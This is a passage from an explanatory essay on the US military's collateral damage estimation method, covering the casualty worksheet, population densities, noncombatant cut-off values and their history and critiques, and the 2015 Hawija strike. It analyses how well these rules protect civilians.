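Shielding relies on something that already stands between the explosion and the collateral object, such as a wall, a building, thick vegetation or, rarely, a hill. Analysts can assess it by hand or with accredited software. Shielding is attractive because it places no restriction on the weapon, but a mistake about the shield can leave exposed people out of the estimate. If the shield is an occupied building, analysts still need to assess the people inside separately.

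Aimpoint offset means moving the point of impact away from the civilians, for example to the far end of a long warehouse. It sometimes allows a larger warhead than the original aimpoint would. The analyst should consider it after a high result at Level 4 and before estimating casualties. On a small target, there may be nowhere to move the aimpoint without missing.

Commanders may try other techniques, but every estimate must also use the authorised techniques and the published radii. Someone must tell the commander, aloud or on the graphic, about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any technique used.

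### What the restrictions cost

The Joint Staff briefing lists the tactical restrictions for each level. Level 1 has none, Level 2 restricts the weapon, Level 3 restricts the weapon and fuze, and Levels 4 and 5 restrict the weapon, fuze and delivery heading. Each added restriction can raise the risk to the mission or to the attacker's forces. The same restriction may add almost no risk in one strike and a great deal in another, depending on the target and the threats nearby.

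The radius tables contain none of this. The European External Action Service states that its version of the method does not account for risk to its own or allied forces. The US procedure shows a commander which restrictions are needed to get a low result, but it does not quantify the risk to aircrew either, or give a formula for comparing that risk with the risk to civilians. If the analyst finds the result undesirably high, he or she next discusses alternatives with the weaponeer, the specialist who matches weapons to targets.

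CICDE describes the risk to civilians as constant from Level 1 to Level 4, because each new restriction makes up for the shorter distance, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as rising. In the US description, a low result means the "lowest" probability of collateral damage at Level 1, a "very low" one at Level 2 and a "slightly elevated" risk at Level 4 for guided weapons. This seems more accurate for the US thresholds. A 10 percent chance of a serious wound and a 1 percent limit on structural damage measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to represent the same risk.

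A method of attack that gives a low result meets the threshold but may not be the least harmful one available, which matters for the duty of precaution. This is because the analyst starts with the fewest restrictions and may stop at the first low result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set the aim of Level 3 as a low estimate with as few tactical restrictions as possible. Suppose a bomb with an ordinary fuze has a radius of 100 m and the nearest house is 101 m away. The result is low, but a delay fuze might still make the occupants considerably safer. If the delay fuze would destroy the target just as well and at no extra risk, the legal duty to minimise civilian harm is a good reason to use it, even though the procedure does not require it.

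### The field estimate

A formal estimate requires imagery, tables and a trained analyst. The training course the Joint Staff outlined in 2009 took 40 hours, including eight hours of practical exercises.

Observers and aircrew can make a quicker field estimate using the same ideas and tables, but it typically stops before Level 4. This is sensible, since an observer under pressure cannot easily judge how well each nearby building would resist blast. The estimate therefore lacks the shortest radii, which are the most useful in a town. If a house lies inside the Level 3 hazard area, the observer can ask for a formal analysis, propose another weapon or wait for the target to move. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want each field estimate recorded so that others can review it later, and they let regional commanders decide who may make one.

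The European External Action Service saves time in another way, by putting the radii for Levels 1 and 2 in the operation plan so that a commander can make a quick check before choosing a particular weapon. But these radii are long, so a quick check will often give a high result when a detailed one would not.

Speed can benefit civilians too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable", because people move and a careful analysis from the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. An observer who can see the street now may know things the imagery does not show, but also has fewer ways to find out that a building is a school, and less time to ask. The Joint Chiefs add that the methodology should not be the only reason for delaying fire on a lawful target, and that it does not limit a commander's right of self-defence. Troops under attack may therefore fire without completing the levels,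 although the law of war still applies to them.

### A worked example

Suppose a force wants to destroy a small enemy command post with one guided bomb. All the numbers here are invented, because the real tables are secret. The bomb has the total error of 10 m calculated earlier, and the table gives three radii that already include it:

- 100 m at Level 3 with an ordinary fuze
- 60 m at Level 3 with a delay fuze
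- 30 m at Level 4, also with a delay fuze

The analyst measures from the aimpoint. In this simplified example, the neighbouring buildings are of the same type, nobody is outdoors, and the post is solid enough to contain the bomb's fragments. The Level 2 radius comes from the longest radius in the Level 3 table, so it must be at least 100 m, and the Level 1 radius is no shorter. Any building closer than 100 m therefore gives a high result at both levels.

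| Buildings near the post | Level 3 (100 m) | Level 3, delay fuze (60 m) | Level 4 (30 m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building 70 m away | High | Low | Not needed | 3 Low, delay fuze |
| One building 45 m away | High | High | Low | 4 Low, delay fuze |
| A shop 10 m away and a house 16 m away | High | High | High | Level 5 |

For the building 70 m away, changing the fuze is enough. The attacker keeps the same bomb but must accept the delay, which may let the post survive. For the building at 45 m, the bomb and fuze are the same, and the result is low only because the analyst relies on people being indoors. An open-air market at that distance would go to Level 5. A field observer without access to Level 4 could not clear the building at 45 m.

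With a delay fuze, a building 60 m away is rated low and one 59 m away is rated high, although the danger to the people inside is almost the same. Accuracy matters more as the distances shrink. If the makers of the table added the total error to the reach of the warhead, the 10 m of error would be a tenth of the longest radius but a third of the shortest. Better coordinates would therefore help most in crowded places, provided the tables took the improvement into account.

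The shop and the house are within all three radii. Suppose that no smaller bomb available would destroy the post. Moving the aimpoint would not work either, because it would have to shift 20 m directly away from the shop, and the bomb would then miss the small post. An attack heading that sends most of the fragments away from the shop and house might reduce the real danger, but the radius in the table would still be 30 m. Both buildings are now collateral concerns, and the analyst has to estimate how many people in them the strike would kill or injure.

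## Calculating how many civilians may be hurt

In the command post example, no change of weapon, fuze or aimpoint kept the shop and the house out of the hazard area. At Level 5 the analyst therefore estimates how many people in the two buildings the strike would kill or injure. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, but several of the inputs are rough averages or rules of thumb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn staff never to present the result as a precise "casualty count".

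### When a strike reaches Level 5

A high result at Level 4 or a special case from Level 1 or 3 leads to Level 5. The special cases are dual-use targets, protected human shields, toxic or environmental hazards, people outdoors, and targets that need a surface or air burst.

A target can also reach Level 5 when nobody is likely to be hurt. If the analyst cannot keep the weapon's effects away from a power line that serves civilians, and nothing else is at risk, the result is "5 Low". A target that has reached Level 5 stays there however small the casualty estimate is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want commanders to know that they are accepting a significant risk of collateral damage when they strike any Level 5 target.

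### The worksheet

The Level 5 worksheet has one row for each collateral concern, which can be a building or a defined outdoor area. The analyst leaves out anything that is shielded from the weapon's effects. Each row ends in three casualty figures: one for day, one for night and one for an "episodic" event such as a religious service or a football match. The same formula gives all three:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

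The analyst fills in the worksheet as follows:

1. Record what the place is used for, for example as a school or a restaurant.
2. Multiply its length, width and number of floors to get the total floor area in square feet.
3. Estimate the fraction of the place inside the effects radius, rounded to a multiple of 5 percent.
4. Multiply the total floor area by this fraction to get the affected area.
5. Look up the population density, in people per 1,000 square feet, for that use and time of day.
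6. Assign a casualty factor of 1.0 or 0.25.
7. Apply the formula for day, night and any episodic event.
8. Add up the rows for each period, then add any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from plumes, floods or contamination. Round each total up to the next whole number.

Human shields go straight into the total without a casualty factor, so ten known shields add ten casualties.

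The fraction affected is an estimate, and in a busy building it can change the result considerably. In a shop of 3,000 square feet, each 5 percent step is 150 square feet, which changes the estimate by 1.5 people at a density of 10 people per 1,000 square feet and a casualty factor of 1.0. The calculation also assumes that people are spread evenly over all the floors. If the customers are all at a counter near the blast, the number in danger will be higher than the worksheet figure, and if the counter is at the far end, it will be lower.

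The fraction also depends on the radius. At Level 4, the analyst may use the weakest building's radius for every building, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff note can produce a higher casualty estimate. The analyst must use the chosen option consistently and tell the commander about the assumptions behind it.

Rounding up adds less than one person to each total, because the analyst rounds only after adding the rows. Rounding matters most for very small estimates. A total of 0.1 becomes 1, so the worksheet shows zero only when the calculated total is exactly zero.

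### Where the population densities come from

Analysts seldom know how many people are in a particular building, so they start from a table of typical population densities. The 2015 instruction includes a version of this table with the densities left blank. It lists more than two dozen uses for buildings and outdoor places, including three kinds of single-family home that differ by wealth and setting. It separates "intensive" outdoor places such as stadiums from "extensive" ones such as parks because crowds in stadiums are much denser.

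Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, produces the population densities. Regional commands tell the laboratory which tables they need most and are responsible for the tables for their own areas. A command may use several tables for one country if the country's regions differ.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Geography* describes the tables as the product of statistics and machine learning, with estimates at regional, national and subnational levels. Monitoring buildings directly is expensive, so the laboratory's model combines surveys, published information and expert judgment. The laboratory's *Human Dynamics Modeling and Simulation* lists emergency response and population mapping among the tables' civilian uses.

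The sources disagree about what a density represents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the densities rest on "standard maximum population densities", which suggests a full building. Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls them "ambient" estimates, which suggests typical occupancy over the period. *Oak Ridge National Lab (ORNL)*, a web page about the laboratory's mapping work, calls them averages. The difference could be large. A restaurant that holds 60 people at lunch may average 15 over the whole day. The laboratory makes the tables, so its description is probably more accurate. If so, a strike at a busy hour could endanger far more people than the worksheet shows.

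The definition of "day" makes this worse. Commands may set their own periods to suit local habits, but if they cannot make a responsible assessment, day runs from the start of morning nautical twilight to the end of evening nautical twilight, the points at which the sun is 12 degrees below the horizon. Under this default, a school is assigned the same population density in the twilight before sunrise as during lessons.

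#### Replacing the table with observation

Commands can use current intelligence instead of the table. Pattern-of-life analysis may show that a workshop closed months ago or that a market is full every Thursday. If the commander on the ground has a better estimate for a particular building, the analyst should use it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have special rules for places where the table is a poor guide. They want analysts to make every effort to find out when people visit a cemetery, and to document the evidence if the casualty estimate is zero. If analysts can't establish the pattern of life for tents, they use the population density for poor rural homes, which could be much too low for a crowded camp of displaced people.

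An observed figure is valid only while the observation continues. If a drone crew counts four people in a house and then leaves, the count soon becomes less reliable, whereas the table's average was never specific to that house or day. Observers can also miss people who stay indoors. An analyst who uses pattern-of-life data must record this on the graphic for the commander and in the target database, so a reviewer can at least see where the number came from.

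### Choosing between 1.0 and 0.25

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the method counts as casualties. A factor of 1.0 means everyone and 0.25 means one in four, with no values in between.

The analyst always uses a factor of 1.0 for people outdoors. For people in buildings near the target, the factor depends on distance. The analyst halves the effects radius to make an inner circle and an outer ring. If any part of a building is in the inner circle, the factor is 1.0 for the whole affected part of the building. If only the outer ring reaches the building, the factor is 0.25. The inner circle covers only a quarter of the hazard area, so the lower factor applies across most of that area.

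The choice of radius depends on where the people are and how the weapon explodes. For guided weapons, the 2015 rules are:

| Where the people are | How the warhead explodes | Radius used | Factor, inner half | Factor, outer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | Buried or inside the target | Level 3, delay fuze | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outdoors | On the surface or in the air | Level 3, ordinary fuze | 1.0 | 1.0 |
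| In a nearby building | Buried or inside the target | Level 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| In a nearby building | On the surface or in the air | Level 3, delay fuze | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| In a dual-use target | Either | Level 3, ordinary fuze | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the fourth row, the analyst uses the delay-fuze radius even though the weapon has no delay. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not explain why, but the likely reason is that the longer radius describes the danger from fragments to someone standing in the open, and walls stop many fragments.

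The method for unguided bombs is similar, except that they have only one Level 3 radius. For artillery, the analyst uses the Level 3 radius for people outdoors and the Level 4 radius for people indoors.

The factors overestimate casualties near the edge of the hazard area. Someone standing in the open at the edge of the Level 3 radius has roughly a 10 percent chance of serious injury, but the worksheet counts that person as a casualty. Indoors, the factor of one in four could be too low just beyond the halfway line, where the real risk may well be higher. Within the inner half, the factor already counts everyone, so any underestimate there must come from errors in the estimated number of people or the area affected.

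### The command post example

The bomb in the example has a delay fuze and a Level 4 radius of 30 m, so the halfway line is 15 m from the aimpoint. The shop is 10 m away, so part of it is in the inner half and its factor is 1.0. The house is 16 m away, entirely in the outer half, so its factor is 0.25.

Both buildings lie wholly within the 30 m radius, but in this example a thick concrete wall shields four-fifths of the shop and half of the house. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts adjust a casualty estimate for shielding but do not specify how to account for a partly shielded building. Here the adjustment is applied to the fraction affected. All the numbers, including the densities, are invented.

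| | House | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Length × width | 40 × 30 ft | 60 × 50 ft |
| Floors | 2 | 1 |
| Total floor area | 2,400 sq ft | 3,000 sq ft |
| Fraction affected | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Affected area | 1,200 sq ft | 600 sq ft |
| People per 1,000 sq ft, day | 3 | 10 |
| People per 1,000 sq ft, night | 6 | 0 |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Casualty estimate, day | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Casualty estimate, night | 1.8 | 0 |

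For the house during the day, the formula gives 1.2 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.9. For the shop, it gives 0.6 × 10 × 1.0 = 6.0. The sum is 6.9, which rounds up to 7. At night the shop is empty, and the house alone gives 1.8, which rounds up to 2.

The result depends heavily on the wall. Without it, the totals would be 32 by day and 4 by night, so an analyst who assumes shielding in a case like this needs good evidence for it.

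Pattern-of-life intelligence could also change the result. The table implies that about seven people are in the house by day. If observers saw 30 people arrive for a family gathering, the density would become 30 divided by 2.4, or 12.5 people per 1,000 square feet, and the figure for the house would rise from 0.9 to 3.75. The day total would then be 9.75, which rounds up to 10.

### People inside a dual-use target

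The worksheet covers only civilians and other protected people, so it leaves out the soldiers in the command post. If the post were also the town's telephone exchange, it would be a dual-use target, and the first row would cover its occupants.

The analyst counts the people in the part of the target that lies within the Level 3 radius for an ordinary fuze, even if the bomb has a delay fuze, which has a shorter radius. The casualty factor is always 1.0. The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify the longer radius by saying that the method does not assume the building shields its occupants from fragments. This makes sense for a bomb that bursts in the same building as the people.

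If the exchange has 16,000 square feet of floor space, all within the radius, and a density of 2 people per 1,000 square feet, it would add 32 casualties to the estimate. A neighbouring building of the same size and density, wholly inside the outer half of the radius, would add 8.

Intelligence staff normally study a dual-use target closely enough to estimate how many people are inside. The analyst uses their estimate if there is one, and otherwise uses the density table.

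The 2015 instruction is not quite consistent about how many of these people to count. The Level 1 rules count everyone in the facility as a civilian casualty unless intelligence is more specific, while the worksheet counts only those in the part within the radius. The worksheet rule presumably applies, because it is more specific and the 2015 revision added it for large facilities. Otherwise, the casualty estimate for a small bomb on one corner of a refinery would include workers half a kilometre away.

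### What the total leaves out

The casualty estimate combines deaths and injuries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff take their definition of "casualty" from military personnel accounting, where it means someone "lost to the organization" because of death, disappearance, illness or injury. This definition suits soldiers better than civilians, for whom it amounts to anyone killed or injured. The instruction does not specify how serious an injury must be to count. The casualty factor probably refers to injuries about as serious as those on which the 10 percent threshold at Levels 1 to 3 is based, though the text does not link the two.

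An estimate of 7 could therefore mean seven deaths, seven broken legs or some mixture, and the worksheet has no column to separate them. The difference is important to a commander judging proportionality. The total also does not distinguish adults from children or show whether the injured could reach a working hospital. It excludes property damage, so wrecking the shop at night would add nothing to the estimate, even though the law requires the commander to consider such damage too.

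The worksheet gives one figure for each period, with no range. *Oak Ridge National Lab (ORNL)* describes the density tables as reporting occupancy with a level of confidence, but the worksheet has nowhere to enter this. Real outcomes may also be far from the average. The table estimates that about seven people are in the affected half of the house at night, and applying the casualty factor gives 1.8 casualties. The strike could injure all seven or perhaps nobody, depending on whether the ceiling falls.

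The totals can also hide who is in danger. Attacking at night reduces the estimate from 7 to 2, which is probably a clear improvement overall, but the figure for the house doubles because the family is at home. A commander who receives only the two totals, without the separate rows of the worksheet, would not see this.

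## Comparing the casualty estimate with a cut-off value

The worksheet estimate for the command post was 7 casualties by day and 2 by night. Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst then compares each figure with the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value (NCV), a number set in advance in the rules of engagement. The comparison mainly determines who may approve the strike. The Pentagon says it stopped using these values in 2018, but the arguments about them apply to any rule that attaches automatic consequences to a casualty estimate.

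### Low, high and "night attack only"

The Secretary of Defense or the President normally sets the cut-off value for an operation. If they issue no guidance, the regional commander may set one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the value to be consistent with the law of war but give no formula for choosing it.

An estimate at or below the cut-off value is "5 Low", and one above it is "5 High". Only one of the figures for day, night and episodic events has to be at or below the cut-off. The analyst then restricts the attack to the periods that meet this condition, with a statement such as "Day attack only" or "Night attack only". The rules also provide for attacking only during an episodic event, which could make sense if a festival draws people away from the flats beside a target.

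If every figure is above the cut-off value, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike, unless orders have delegated that power. The military calls such a target "sensitive". A target with a low casualty estimate can also be sensitive, for instance if the weapon's effects would cross a border.

The result for the command post depends on the cut-off value. All three values here are invented:

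| Cut-off value | Day estimate of 7 | Night estimate of 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above | Above | 5 High |
| 5 | Above | Below | 5 Low, night attack only |
| 10 | Below | Below | 5 Low, no restriction on timing |

With a cut-off value of 5, the local commander may approve a night attack using the bomb, fuze and aimpoint that the analyst assessed. If the cut-off value is 0, the decision goes to Washington unless the calculated total for at least one period is exactly zero, because analysts round up.

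A small error in the estimate can change the result even when a much larger one does not. Without the shielding wall, the estimates were 32 by day and 4 by night, and a cut-off value of 5 still gives "night attack only". But if the analyst includes the wall and judges that it shields nine-tenths of the shop instead of four-fifths, the day estimate falls from 7 to 4 and the restriction no longer applies.

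Officials and journalists often describe cut-off values as numbers of deaths, but the 2015 estimate also counts injuries, so the reported figures are hard to compare.

### Why a low result does not make a strike lawful

The cut-off value usually applies to a theatre or a class of targets, but legality depends on the particular strike. Suppose the enemy has moved its staff out of the command post and left behind one radio, which it could replace by morning. The night estimate is still 2 and the result is still "5 Low", but two civilian casualties could well be excessive for destroying a radio.

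Suppose instead that officers in the post are directing an assault that will overrun a nearby town before dark. A day attack has an estimate of 7, so the commander would presumably need higher approval, because the low estimate applies only to a night attack. But stopping the assault could have enough military value that seven casualties would not be excessive. The attack would then satisfy the proportionality rule even though its estimate exceeded the cut-off value.

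As Just Security notes, the legal test depends on what the attacker expected at the time, and a cut-off value that officials chose months earlier cannot reflect that expectation. A low casualty estimate also does not show that the attacker has met the separate duty to take precautions.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff restate the proportionality rule in the Level 5 instructions of the 2015 text, but they also call the cut-off value the "primary decision aid" for determining whether force may be used and who may approve it. A hurried reader could conclude that a low casualty estimate is enough to decide both.

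### From Iraq to the campaign against Islamic State

The practice seems to have begun in response to a cancelled strike on 7 October 2001, the first day of the US campaign in Afghanistan. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who headed the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference several months later to agree on limits in advance. A commander could then answer a lawyer's objection by pointing out that the limit was six and only four people were present. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the limits were meant to make some strikes easier to approve as well as to restrain others.

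#### Iraq in 2003

Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting at the time of the invasion of Iraq, told Salon that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush had to approve any strike in the invasion expected to kill 30 civilians (*When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?*, 2007). Human Rights Watch put the threshold at more than 30. Garlasco's version corresponds to a cut-off value of 29 in the terms of the 2015 instruction.

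Garlasco said that about 300 targets exceeded the limit in January 2003. The Air Force changed bomb sizes, fuzes and angles of attack until only about 25 did. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that 24 to 28 targets remained above the limit, that staff briefed Bush on them, and that forces struck 20 of them.

The limit gave civilians less protection in strikes on Iraqi leaders. Crews often carried out these strikes at short notice, and a cut-off value offers little protection if nobody has time to make a proper estimate to compare with it. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of these strikes because of perceived time pressure. None of the 50 strikes killed its intended target, and the four that the organisation investigated killed 42 civilians.

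#### Afghanistan

Policy in Afghanistan was stricter, although accounts differ. In 2007 a NATO spokesman described a "zero tolerance" policy for planned strikes but acknowledged that US forces on a separate counterterrorism mission had looser rules. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research on US targeting, that in about 2010 even one expected civilian casualty in a planned strike required approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher. A retired officer told Military Times (2016) that the value in Afghanistan that year was nine, and that it had reached 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007.

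McNeal's account has better support, since he drew on official documents and interviews, while the newspaper relied on one officer's memory. But both could be right if the cut-off value varied between targets or changed during the year.

These limits applied to planned strikes. Salon reported that strikes in support of troops under fire were much more common and left no time for a formal estimate. The deputy director of the US air operations centre in Qatar said that most civilian deaths happened in those circumstances.

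#### Islamic State

Early in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the cut-off for most targets was zero. In the autumn of 2015, the Pentagon let Sean MacFarland, the general in charge of the campaign, approve riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's consent. Six defence officials described the new system to Military Times as a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. In several areas the cut-off was 10 casualties, and in pockets of heavy fighting it could be higher. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last only hours. The riskiest strikes still went to the White House for approval.

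Advisers to the new Defense Secretary, James Mattis, were considering a higher number for Iraq by January 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017).

It is unclear how much these changes contributed to civilian deaths. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the value was lower, but the article does not present that evidence. A report summarised by the Soufan Center found that delegating approval was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties. Both claims can be true, because a force can let a junior officer approve strikes without raising the value. In this campaign, the Pentagon raised the value and delegated approval at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

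### The dispute over the number

Defenders see the cut-off value as a way to allocate authority. McNeal separates the estimate, which predicts the effects of a strike, from the rules of engagement, which specify who must decide. On this view, the value limits which strikes a commander may approve, much as a spending limit restricts which purchases a manager may approve. The commander has no duty to order a strike that falls below the value, and such a strike can still be disproportionate.

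Sarah Holewinski, who directed Human Rights Watch's Washington office, gave a different reason for keeping a value, which is that it makes officials entering a new theatre of war discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Without "an NCV, or something like that," she told Defense Daily, "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation." Her argument does not require a particular number, or any number at all if something else forces the discussion. Woods added that commanders who fight from the air are too far removed from the people below and need a check of this kind.

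Accounts of how requests were handled cast some doubt on how strong the check was. Gersten recalled asking Central Command's commander, Lloyd Austin, for permission to exceed the limit, and said that Austin always told him to use his own judgment. For Iraq, Business Insider cites an account by the author Andrew Cockburn in which commanders asked at least 50 times to risk 30 or more civilian lives and were never refused. But Garlasco remembered two refusals, both for buildings that housed foreign journalists.

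The limit may have had an effect even though the approval rate was high. Commanders may have asked for approval only when they had a strong case, and the rate leaves out strikes that planners changed or dropped to avoid asking. The fall from 300 high targets to 25 suggests that the limit changed many plans before they reached Rumsfeld.

#### Stricter than the law

A low cut-off value can protect civilians more than the law requires. If the value is zero, a commander needs higher approval for any strike expected to injure even one civilian, however important the target. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, criticized a value of zero as far stricter than the law. He told Defense Daily that such caution prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

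This objection to a value of zero is serious if higher approval is slow or rarely given, but weaker if commanders can get permission with one phone call, as Gersten said he could. The restriction can hardly have caused long delays when Austin approved Gersten's requests immediately, though Defense Daily also quotes Gersten as saying that a full discussion of a target could take hours.

#### A licence up to the limit

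Critics worry that commanders will treat any number below the limit as acceptable. *Civilian casualties are not inevitable* (McDonell, 2017) multiplies the coalition's 4,589 acknowledged strikes in 2016 by a limit of 10 civilian deaths per strike and concludes that US policy tolerated up to 45,890 civilian deaths. The figure is a poor estimate of actual deaths, because planners expected no casualties in most strikes. McDonell himself says actual deaths were far lower, citing Airwars' minimum count of 2,831.

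Analysts compare the cut-off value with the estimate for one target at a time, so the cut-off does not limit total expected casualties across several strikes. Under a limit of 5, a commander could approve 20 strikes with estimates of 5 each, for a total of 100 expected casualties, without the cut-off requiring a superior's approval for any of them.

Gersten's account of the 2001 conference also gives the critics some support. If the cut-off was meant to let a commander overrule a lawyer because the estimate was four casualties and the cut-off was six, it was already being used as permission to attack.

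#### One price for every target

Another objection is that a single number treats a minor commander and a senior leader alike. This objection fits the rule of 30 in 2003 better than later practice. Gersten said that the value against Islamic State was typically zero for a low-level commander, while a target such as Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30. A sliding scale takes more account of military advantage, but its values are set in advance for categories of target. With such a scale, officers may be more tempted to treat the number as the proportionality judgment itself.

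McDonell objected partly to the variation between countries. He contrasted a limit of zero in Afghanistan, where civilian deaths strained relations with the government, with a limit of 10 in Iraq and Syria. He took any limit above zero as a sign that the United States valued foreign lives less than American ones. The difference between countries does show that politics influenced the limits. But the proportionality rule permits some expected civilian deaths, so his objection to any limit above zero is an objection to the rule itself.

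#### Working down to the number

A limit also gives analysts a reason to get the estimate below it. In 2003 this apparently led the Air Force to choose different bombs, fuzes and angles, as the duty of precaution requires. The danger is that an analyst could also get below the limit by changing an assumption, as with the wall beside the shop. A reviewer who saw only "5 Low" could not tell whether the analyst had changed the attack or the assumption. Garlasco described changes to the weapons and their delivery, and did not accuse anyone of adjusting assumptions.

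Planners may also stop too early. Under the 2003 rule, they no longer need a senior signature once an estimate has fallen from 35 to 29, although another change of weapon might reduce it to 10.

#### Graham's legal assessment

Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* (International Criminal Law Review), considered whether using the value in the campaign against Islamic State was a war crime. He rejected that claim because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires a particular state of mind for a conviction, and having a cut-off value does not prove that a commander had it.

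But Graham also insisted that commanders and targeting staff must not apply the value "presumptively" or "conclusively". They should not presume that a strike below the limit is proportionate, let alone treat the number as settling the question. This seems right, and it means the cut-off value is defensible as an approval rule only if someone still judges each strike. Graham's point also leaves open whether a strike could break the proportionality rule without anyone being guilty of a crime.

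### Removal in 2018 and the rules since

The Pentagon removed cut-off values from the methodology in the next edition of the instruction, 3160.01C. "We did not find them to be either effective or useful," a spokesman told Defense Daily in 2021, without offering data. Garlasco, by then an adviser to the Dutch civilian protection group PAX, also thought the value had served little purpose, because the Pentagon did not check its predictions against actual deaths.

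The practical effect is harder to know. The cut-off value came from the rules of engagement, which are usually secret, so later orders may have contained a number even though the value was removed from the methodology. The public also cannot see what now makes a Level 5 result high.

Garlasco said that civilian harm mitigation had replaced the cut-off value. Mitigation is a broader set of practices that includes training, planning, tracking and investigating casualties, and making amends. The Pentagon adopted a plan along these lines in 2022, and *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the plan's call for real-time mapping of where civilians are. The plan could address causes of harm that a threshold misses, such as bad intelligence. But it needs staff to carry it out, whereas a threshold in the rules of engagement applies even when nobody has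 been assigned to protect civilians.

Much of that staff has gone. The programme shrank from 40 people to nine by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to Lawfare. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that Pentagon bodies had also stopped funding the programme's data platform and convening its steering committee. The department might therefore be breaking its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. In August, Rose and Allam reported that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the programme (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026).

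The Trump administration gave senior officers authority to attack officially designated terrorist groups without asking the White House (Air Force Times, 2025). That authority depends on who the target is, and the article mentions no limit on expected civilian casualties. An official told CBS News that the faster process could weaken terrorist groups sooner but inherently raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties. Hegseth confirmed the CBS report and later told senior officers that US forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement" (Just Security).

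Human Rights Watch (2026) said he had also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm during operations. If so, the military has lost some of the people most likely to start the conversation that Holewinski wanted to force with a cut-off value.

No casualty threshold for US operations in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025 (Zahn, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, 2026). The count excludes deaths in the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The totals do not show how many of these casualties anyone predicted before the strikes, or who approved the risk.

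## How estimates compare with what strikes actually do

Rules that tie approval to a casualty estimate work only if the estimate is reasonably accurate. Checking this requires comparing the estimate with the number of people the strike killed or injured, but the public seldom sees both numbers for the same strike. One of the fullest records concerns a 2015 strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija. Staff estimated that the strike would cause no civilian casualties, but it killed at least 70 civilians.

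### What the estimate leaves out

In its 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff said the methodology does not account for weapon malfunctions, operational delivery errors, altered tactics, or unknown passers-by and their property. The method also leaves out secondary explosions, and its radius tables assume a standard terrain.

| Left out | Example | What planners could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon malfunction | A guidance failure sends a bomb into the next street | How often that type of weapon fails |
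| Delivery error beyond the normal scatter | A crew enters the wrong coordinates | Little about any particular strike |
| Altered tactics | The aircraft attacks from a direction that nobody assessed | That the estimate no longer applies |
| Unpredictable passers-by | A taxi stops outside the target | Roughly how busy the street is |
| Secondary explosion | Ammunition inside the target goes off | Often that explosives are there, less often how much |
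| Unusual terrain | Fragments travel further over flat, open ground | The terrain, from maps and imagery |

These exclusions are understandable, because no table can give the chance that a taxi will stop outside a particular building at a particular minute. But leaving something out of the estimate has the same effect as counting it as zero, and a commander who sees only the total cannot tell whether a risk was left out or estimated to be zero.

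The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) treats people who use a canal, a borderline case, as transient, and leaves commanders to decide from experience and current intelligence how many people are normally there by day and by night.

The Joint Chiefs call the estimate a "conservative characterization of the risk of collateral damage". This is often fair when a weapon works as planned, because the rounded-up radii and the casualty factor of 1.0 tend to raise the estimate. But the factors it leaves out mostly make it lower than it would otherwise be. A dud bomb may spare people, while a passer-by or an exploding ammunition store can only add to the harm. The estimate may therefore be too high in most strikes and far too low in a few.

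### The strike on Hawija

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where Islamic State built car bombs. American staff had developed the target and prepared the collateral damage estimate. The US military later released a partly redacted file on the strike, U.S. Central Command's *Index of Exhibits*, which includes emails from those staff.

The result was "5 Low", restricted to night attack. Several civilian buildings stood near the factory, so the planners chose delay fuzes. They expected the bombs to affect only one of those buildings, a shed, and estimated zero casualties at night. The cut-off value was also zero, so an estimate of one casualty would have made the result high.

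The chief of targets at the air operations centre wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking the attack to get a result the commander could approve. Those requesting strikes in this campaign often wanted to destroy a building completely but also wanted a low estimate. To satisfy both demands, his staff sometimes had to use a great many small bombs.

#### What the planners knew

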